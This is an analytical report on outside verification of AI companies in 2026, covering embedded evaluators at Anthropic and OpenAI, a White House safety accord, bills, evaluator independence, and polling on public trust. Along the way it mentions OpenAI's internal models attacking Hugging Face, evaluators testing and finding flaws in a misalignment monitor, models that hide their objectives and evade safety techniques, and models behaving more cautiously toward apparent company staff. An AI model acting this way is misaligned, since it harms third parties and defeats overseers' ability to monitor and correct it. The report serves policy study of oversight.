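On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

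Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions METR publishes. Anthropic can still redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding just because it is unfavorable.

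The arrangement was a smaller change than it seemed in September. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and in March one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring. Some of what METR published about Anthropic in the autumn would probably have appeared without the pledge. But the reports came quickly. One on October 20 reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk of its models misbehaving in high-stakes settings, and two on November 5 were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

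### What Anthropic redacted

The speed of Anthropic's research matters because AI that helps build its successors could make progress too fast for anyone to manage. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes an unpublished version of the report, which adds that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company still thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low.

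METR read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

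METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review came out, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so it is unclear whether METR influenced the decision.

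The public therefore learned something through the access that it could not have learned from Anthropic. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a broader right than Amodei had described in September. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions existed, and say whether a finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

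Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that wants AI to advance more slowly has good reason not to publish information that would speed it up. But the same information is also very valuable to Anthropic's competitors, and a company that cared only about market share would have redacted much the same things, so readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

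An inspection can be useful even when its evidence stays secret, and the chemical treaty also protects companies' secrets. METR apparently saw a great deal of evidence that the public didn't. The larger weakness is that Anthropic decided what to redact, whereas governments had agreed on the chemical treaty's rules beforehand. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but nobody outside Anthropic could overrule them.

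The redactions also matter more because the question was so difficult. A chemical inspector mostly has to establish whether a plant is making something it shouldn't. Much of METR's evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but the redactions prevent them from checking, so they have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

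### OpenAI's narrower trial

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not allow METR and Redwood Research to assess the safeguards that had failed to stop the attack, but it later opened one part of them to outside testing. One employee from each organization spent three weeks, with deep access, testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehavior. Their report, published on October 22, describes a number of vulnerabilities that were new to the company or to the field.

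According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company has since widened its monitoring to every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR for another test of the monitoring. Two outsiders with three weeks and good access found real problems, and the company responded, which is probably the best evidence so far that voluntary access can make AI development safer.

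The promised program of embedded evaluators came on November 16, when OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

| Evaluator | What it is to examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, followed by two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
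| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, with nothing published about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

None of this amounts to a permanent team with an employee's access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's access as "not comparable" to that. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve each member of the team.

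Critics particularly objected to the limits on evaluators' access to employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", but that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to them and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

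Her complaint seems right, because an evaluator who can read a model's reasoning but not the staff's messages would struggle to learn what the staff had noticed before an incident like the one in July. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to a million documents is as useless as access to none, because an auditor mainly needs people who can explain the documents.

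OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first six weeks with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend, since the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of them. If Transluce found something alarming about a similar model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it could not tell the public.

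The agreements do make it harder for OpenAI to obstruct the evaluators quietly. Transluce will publish which requests for access the company granted and refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. A refusal therefore reduces public trust in the company, though how much depends on whether anyone reads the report and cares.

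We can't judge the results yet. At the earliest, Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January and Apollo's four months in mid-March. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of this, but thought the company seemed to be backing away from what Altman had promised.

The position at the other large developers is less clear. METR says it has worked with Google DeepMind and Meta on pilot risk assessments, and Musk supported Amodei's plan in a post on X in September, but neither gives outsiders a permanent place inside a company.

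### The White House accord

By November, OpenAI could cite an easier promise than Altman's pledge of September 12. When it described its program, it referred to commitments it had made to the White House and, as Mowshowitz noticed, left out the pledge.

Those commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. Six companies signed it, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting. They agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the company's response. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told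 the meeting that the industry needed to build public confidence in its technology.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 White House commitments, whose promises about public trust involved no outside checks. It is voluntary, though the administration was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

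The accord's most obvious loophole is the choice of assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Each company can therefore pick its own assessor, even the firm that helped design its controls, and agree on a narrow scope. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments that differ enormously in rigor, and their customers might not know the difference. The gap is real, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from the stricter rules she wants.

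A weak agreement like this can do harm as well as good. It probably got Meta and Nvidia to promise more than they otherwise would have. But it also gave OpenAI a lower standard that the November program could plausibly meet. An industry program with the same requirements for everyone has to be acceptable to its least willing member, and the most ambitious members can then settle for those requirements too.

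### Choosing the inspectors in law

SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state decide who may verify AI companies' claims. By January 1, 2028, a state agency would have to certify independent organizations able to test frontier models. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, but it still had to go to the governor before it could become law. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, contrasts the bill with the approach in Europe, where authorities had already appointed 60 independent experts in June.

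Certification would close part of the loophole in the accord, because a company could no longer call anyone it liked a qualified verifier. It would not by itself give a verifier access to the company. A company might also still choose among the certified organizations, which would then have some reason to compete for its business by being easy to work with. Public officials can avoid this problem by assigning the inspectors themselves, as the OPCW does when it sends a team to a chemical plant.

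Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a third arrangement, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The talks were under way before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so neither can have prompted them. Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

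FINRA would be a much stronger model than the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. A chemical company that disliked Responsible Care could leave the association and keep making chemicals. If AI companies copied FINRA's expertise and industry funding without compulsory membership, they would get something closer to the chemical program. In September the three companies were still only talking. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official complaining that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything".

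Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Nuclear operators do something similar through INPO, but they have few secrets to lose, while Anthropic was trying to protect secrets in METR's report.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In September, OpenAI backed a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which then would have required companies to embed outside evaluators. A revised version would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but would not set binding federal safety standards. Neither bill had become law by early December. A company can more easily support embedded evaluators in general than government inspectors,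 because the government could act on what its inspectors find.

### Who counts as independent

The case against METR is largely about personal ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR. Critics, including some in the White House, see several evaluators as too close to the leading companies. Some also distrust the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI.

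These two complaints imply opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might go easy on the company, whereas one who thinks AI could kill everyone might exaggerate AI's dangers. METR's published work doesn't fit the first suspicion very well, since METR contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold and found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. But favoritism could also keep an evaluator from asking some questions, and readers can't detect that from a published report.

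Replacing METR with people who have no ties to the industry would be difficult, because few people understand how companies train frontier models, and most of those who do have worked at such a company. Chiodo wants an audit team to have an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has also stressed expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

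INPO solved this by openly using industry insiders. That works reasonably well because its grades are meant for other operators and their insurer, who can judge the inspectors' competence and want bad plants to improve. AI evaluators are supposed to reassure the public as well, and an insider's opinion is less persuasive to people who distrust insiders.

Evaluators who work inside a company form new ties to it. Chiodo imagines auditors with a badge and a desk enjoying Friday drinks with the staff, who become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators could reduce this risk, and Apollo's four-month limit happens to help. But frequent rotation also deprives evaluators of the knowledge that makes embedding useful, so it may be better to have several organizations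 inside at once, with different backgrounds and reasons to catch each other's mistakes.

Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most auditors. It says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Companies do give it free use of their models, but OpenAI's $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation came to less than 0.6 percent of that sum. METR's dependence on access is more worrying than its dependence on credits, because it could pay for the credits itself but could not buy access to OpenAI if the company refused.

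Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but a business that may one day be for sale still has reason to keep a rich potential buyer happy. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but that rule would not cover this case. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's own rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

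Evaluators also have to keep companies' secrets safe. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. If someone stole Anthropic's research data from METR, every AI company would have a good excuse to refuse outside evaluators.

Evaluators who resemble employees also pose a technical problem. Transluce reported in August that frontier models adapt their behavior to who the user seems to be, and tend to give more cautious answers to people who work at AI companies. The average effect was small, but a model might mistake an embedded evaluator using company equipment for an employee, and the evaluator would then see slightly better behavior than ordinary users do.

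### Early Responsible Care or the later version?

AI companies already let outsiders see more than chemical companies did under either version of Responsible Care. Chemical companies at first graded themselves, and even the later auditors mainly checked management systems. METR examined the evidence for a specific claim about risk and published its disagreement. The AI companies also moved faster. Anthropic let in embedded evaluators three months after the Hugging Face incident, while chemical companies took about two decades after Bhopal to make outside audits compulsory.

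AI companies' obligations are still closer to those of chemical companies in the mid-1990s. The nearest equivalent to OpenAI's trial is the optional review of 1994, although OpenAI gives its evaluators much more freedom to publish. Each AI company chooses its own evaluators, sets the terms of their access, and can stop inviting them. Certified Responsible Care, by contrast, applied one standard to every member of the association, and a company that refused the audit could not remain a member in good standing.

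The White House accord, with its internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, looks more like the certified version of the chemical industry's program on paper. It lacks the accredited auditors and common standard that gave certification substance. Adding them would improve the accord, but perhaps only modestly, because the chemical audits do not seem to have reduced emissions or accidents. An auditor can confirm that an AI company's controls work as designed even if the design is far too weak for the models the company is building.

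Evaluators' power to make a company act may matter more than whether the company gets a certificate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions about developing AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that companies should have to fix the problems that outsiders find. Under the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators can warn the public, and at OpenAI they can also warn the board, but they cannot stop a training run.

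## December 2026: who can make an AI company pay for lost trust

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop a training run, so the effect of a bad report depends on who reads it and what they can do to the company. AI companies have many critics who can harm them, but several of the most effective critics want things that no inspector could provide.

### The public and the users

Most Americans distrusted AI companies well before the Hugging Face incident. In February, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Fifty-nine percent answered "not too much" or "none", the same share as in August 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026, full results). Only 8 percent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence.

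Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Gallup and Bentley University asked respondents, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The question covers a bank that screens loan applicants with AI as well as OpenAI, so the survey is weaker evidence about trust in AI developers than it seems.

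Polls taken after the incident were also unfavorable to the industry. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults in late September, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that nearly three in four respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

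One comparison suggests that the incident changed few minds. In February, 63 percent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64 percent of AP-NORC's respondents said it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The two polls used different samples and wording, which could hide a small shift but probably not a large one.

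Only one of these polls comes close to asking whether outside checks would restore trust. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that in an online survey of 1,000 adults on August 18, 72 percent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55 percent said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. The sample was not random, and the question included a good reason for a pause, which probably increased support. The question also didn't specify who would do the evaluating.

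Distrust has not driven users away. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, two months after it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A year earlier, ChatGPT had just over 800 million, according to Tech.eu. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion over about the same period, according to PPC Land.

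These figures are worldwide, and some people may have left OpenAI without visibly changing them. Still, there has been nothing like the boycott of Dow's plastic wrap. Shoppers could easily give up Saran Wrap, but someone who uses a chatbot at work every day would have to change how they work.

Even among people who use AI every day, 78 percent wanted a slowdown in Just Capital's survey, and 72 percent said it would make them trust AI models more. Verification would apparently please these customers, but the company gains little from that if they keep using the product anyway.

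### Neighbors who can say no

People who live near proposed data centers have been much more effective. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters opposed the developments, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

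Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned data centers outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. A few other measures were only advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews of industrial projects.

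The industry was losing projects before the vote. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. The second-quarter figure was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites another firm, Relae, which counted only outright cancellations and found 16, worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11, and the developers withdrew the other five.

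The companies do not lose all of that money, because a developer that one town turns away can often build in another. Uko (2026) notes in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that investment in data centers was still rising. Many of the projects belong to cloud companies and property developers, so for an AI company like Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power, the opposition mainly means higher prices and longer waits.

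Even so, the cost is large compared with the price of an audit. The average project cancelled in the third quarter was worth $4 billion. If moving it elsewhere cost just 1 percent of that (an invented figure), that would be $40 million, or eight times the $5 million a year that a very thorough audit of an AI company might cost. Companies would willingly pay for such audits if the audits led towns to accept data centers.

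There is little reason to think outside evaluations would win over voters who object to data centers, since showing that OpenAI's models don't deceive their developers does nothing to lower electricity bills. Voters told reporters that they worried about electricity and water, noise, and the amount of land data centers take up. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door.

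A different kind of inspector, one who independently measures a data center's air pollution and water use, might help a little. In Memphis, local groups objected to pollution from an xAI data center and to the lack of public oversight, and Relae thinks openness with communities is becoming more important. Independent measurements could settle some of these disputes, much as residents near a pulp mill could tell whether the smell had gone, but they would do less for people who don't want the building there at all.

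Some of the votes may also have been protests against AI in general. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent of Americans would oppose a data center in their community, up from 65 percent in March. Some voters may have been worried about unsafe models and had few ways to show it besides a ballot measure on zoning. Verification might win over those voters, but nobody seems to know how many there are.

### Customers, insurers and investors

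Business customers can hurt an AI company more easily than the public can, because each business spends far more than an individual. The Council on Foreign Relations describes finance, health care and life sciences as three of the largest buyers of AI. Verification could give executives in these industries the assurance they want. They can also turn to open models, which many companies are trying out and can inspect and run themselves. Olson reports that some American businesses use Chinese open models to save money and to protect themselves from frontier companies that might become competitors.

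The US government has punished an AI company more openly than any other customer has, though not for having unsafe models. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

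Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic lost a customer because it set limits on what it would supply, whereas Dow lost customers for supplying the military. Verification cannot resolve a dispute like this, because the two sides disagree about what the models should be allowed to do, not about whether Anthropic is telling the truth.

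Insurers made nuclear operators take inspections seriously, but they have less power over AI companies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry. If insurers can't cover such a loss, they can't press for inspections by threatening to withdraw that cover. They could still ask for an audit before insuring smaller losses, such as a customer's claim after a data leak, but no AI insurer seems to have an arrangement like the one for nuclear utilities.

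Anthropic needs investors to trust it because it is selling shares to the public. In September, people expected it to seek $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation, according to Olson. At that price, a 0.1 percent change in its value would be $2 billion, hundreds of times the yearly cost of even a thorough audit. A favorable report could therefore pay for itself many times over, but a damaging one could be very expensive.

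Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank about the dangers of AI, devoting more than 90 of its roughly 300 pages to risks and warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. These warnings are weak evidence of what worries Anthropic's managers most, since companies list risks partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding something. But Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline, which would make inspection harder for outside evaluators too.

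So far, investors have reacted most clearly to calls for caution rather than to danger. On September 12 and 13, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause in AI development, and markets around the world dipped that Monday. Olson attributes the dip to fears that slower AI development would hurt economic growth. The pledge to admit evaluators came out the same weekend, so the dip doesn't clearly show what investors think about inspection. But it suggests they might dislike an inspection that delayed a profitable model. After Bhopal, by contrast, investors marked down chemical companies because of the accident.

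### Employees

Employees have probably influenced AI companies' offers of access more than any other group. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that Jacob Coxon's resignation, shortly before Anthropic's pledge, was awkwardly timed because the company's prospectus was due about three weeks later.

Axios reported on November 24 in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

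OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Both answers suggest that the companies take their staff seriously, as expected when a few hundred researchers are so hard to replace.

Verification would meet only some of the employees' demands. They already know more about the models than an evaluator does, so they would learn little from a report. It could still help them by making public what they are not free to say, or by giving managers a reason to delay a model. OpenAI's current limits on interviews and publication make this difficult. Better terms would still not satisfy employees who want training to stop.

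### Regulators and courts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel AI companies to provide information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

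The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which gives companies reasons both to accept outside verification and to avoid it. A company whose safety claims have passed an independent check is harder to accuse of deceiving customers. But if an evaluator's report contradicts a company's claims, it could become evidence against the company. A company could reduce that risk by promising less in public, as several did when they weakened their safety frameworks in 2025.

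Public Citizen and other nonprofits want much more than accurate claims. On November 12 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

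Probably no inspection report would persuade the plaintiffs to drop the case. A clean report would show that a company had followed its procedures, but the plaintiffs think the work should stop entirely. A win for the plaintiffs would hurt the companies more than anything else described here, though a court may well be reluctant to halt a whole industry's research under a general law about business practices.

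### What an inspector could settle

Outside checks could answer some of the complaints far more fully than others. For *The AI Trust Report*, published by the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) asked 1,048 American adults in May whether they agreed with a list of criticisms of AI companies. The last column is a judgment about what an evaluator with good access could do.

| Criticism | Share who agree | Could inspection answer it? |
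|---|---|---|
| Their products spread misinformation or fake content | 39% | Partly, by testing safeguards against misuse |
| Their products threaten jobs | 38% | No |
| They collect and misuse personal data | 33% | Mostly, by checking what they do with the data |
| They dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk | 33% | Mostly, by comparing public claims with internal evidence |
| They have too much influence | 30% | No |
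| They waste electricity and water | 29% | No, though independent measurements could correct false claims |
| There is a real risk that their products will end human civilization | 20% | Partly, by testing models and safeguards |

These figures suggest that fear of catastrophe is a minor reason for the public's distrust, although 73 percent told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned future AI systems could threaten humanity's existence. The incident may have contributed to the gap, but the wording probably explains more of it. People can much more easily say they are concerned about something that could happen than agree that there is a real risk it will.

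The order of people's worries also depends on whether a survey asks what they expect or what matters most to them. Gallup found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. But in March, Just Capital asked 2,012 adults to rank issues against each other for *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*. They ranked preventing harm and deception, keeping humans in charge, and protecting personal data highest, ahead of jobs and the environment.

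Just Capital's August survey gives a rough estimate of how much distrust inspection could address. Just Capital asked people who supported a slowdown which concern they most wanted companies to deal with. Of these supporters, 21 percent chose privacy and security, 20 percent chose safety or loss of control, and 16 percent chose accuracy. Another 20 percent chose lost jobs or overreliance on AI, and the rest named nothing specific. An evaluator could at least examine the first three concerns, which together were the main concern of 57 percent of these supporters, or about 41 percent of all adults.

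That is a large group, but it would also have to believe the evaluator. In 2025 Gallup found that majorities favored independent expert testing, and Quinnipiac found wide support for independent safety benchmarks even if they slowed AI down. People agree much less about who should do the evaluating. In the August survey the most popular choice, a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, got only 23 percent, while 18 percent preferred a coalition of technology leaders and 20 percent weren't sure. Pew found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

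AI companies have sometimes paid private evaluators and hired away their staff, which raises the suspicion that evaluators depend on their clients. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that companies instead give money to a separate nonprofit, which would then fund the evaluators. This would help reduce the suspicion, although the money would still come from the companies.

### One reputation or several?

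A careful company may gain nothing from being inspected if people can't tell it from the others. Most pollsters ask about AI companies as a group, so their results can't show whether people would judge each company separately. Morning Consult asks about individual companies, and in March and April it found that 73 percent of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and 80 percent had none of xAI, compared with 44 percent for OpenAI. If most people have never thought about a company, they will probably judge it by what they have heard about AI in general.

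People distinguish between the companies they know. Net trust in Gemini (trust minus distrust) rose six points in a year, while xAI's fell 5.5 points. Among people who had heard of xAI, 37 percent distrusted it, making it the fifth most distrusted of nearly 3,200 brands. These differences may have little to do with safety, since people also know Gemini as a Google product and xAI as Elon Musk's company. The figures also predate July, so they can't show whether the Hugging Face incident hurt OpenAI alone.

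Other groups vary in how much they distinguish between AI companies. Voters in Ohio banned data centers regardless of who would use them. The nonprofits sued five companies together, and the FTC is investigating Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic alone, and a bank choosing a model can compare the suppliers' records. Researchers deciding where to work presumably know the differences between companies better than anyone.

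AI companies thus share one reputation with the general public, but each has its own with customers and employees. Inspecting a single company should help its reputation most with customers and employees. This may be why Amodei talks about recruits and customers when he explains how one company's good practice spreads to others. All the large companies would probably have to accept inspection to improve the public's opinion of AI.

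### The chemical industry around 1990

AI companies now have the same three problems that led chemical companies to adopt Responsible Care. Politicians are drafting stricter laws, towns are refusing new facilities, and skilled people have doubts about working for AI companies. Public distrust is similar too. In 1990, 58 percent of Americans had an unfavorable opinion of the chemical industry, and 59 percent now have little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, though the two poll questions differed.

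Many people near a chemical plant feared a leak, so a company could at least try to reassure them with safety checks and plant tours. A data center's neighbors, by contrast, mostly complain about things other than the AI models, and the people who do fear the models live everywhere. Those people have no local permit to contest unless somebody wants to build a data center near them.

The chemical industry apparently never became popular either, even after two decades of compulsory audits. In Morning Consult's 2026 ranking of 198 brand categories by public distrust, tobacco is first, chemicals are second and AI is tenth. Chemical companies still went on building plants and selling their products. AI companies may also be able to do business without being trusted, which weakens the argument that they need verification to survive.

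By the late 1990s, the chemical treaty's trade penalties and demands from large customers also gave chemical companies commercial reasons to accept inspections. No AI company now loses an export market by refusing them. Foreign users seem unlikely to demand inspections soon, because most are less suspicious than Americans. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and the United States ranks 21st. The percentage of people who trust ChatGPT minus the percentage who distrust it is 18 points in the United States, compared with 55 in Brazil and 72 in India.

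## After 2026: what a deadlier AI accident would and would not change

The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, and it seems to have changed few Americans' minds about AI. Many people who work on AI policy expect a deadly accident to have a much larger effect, perhaps enough to make outside inspection very hard for companies to refuse. Past disasters partly support this expectation, but some led to weak or misdirected laws, and many led to no reform at all.

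### When disasters lead to reform

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster or crisis that suddenly draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon, who coined it in 1984, thought reform needed three things at once: a problem people had noticed, a solution already worked out, and a favorable political mood. A disaster gets the problem noticed but does not necessarily bring the other two.

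*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how Thomas Birkland, a co-author, made the idea of a focusing event precise enough to test. He defined a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals that harm is possible, mostly to a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get.

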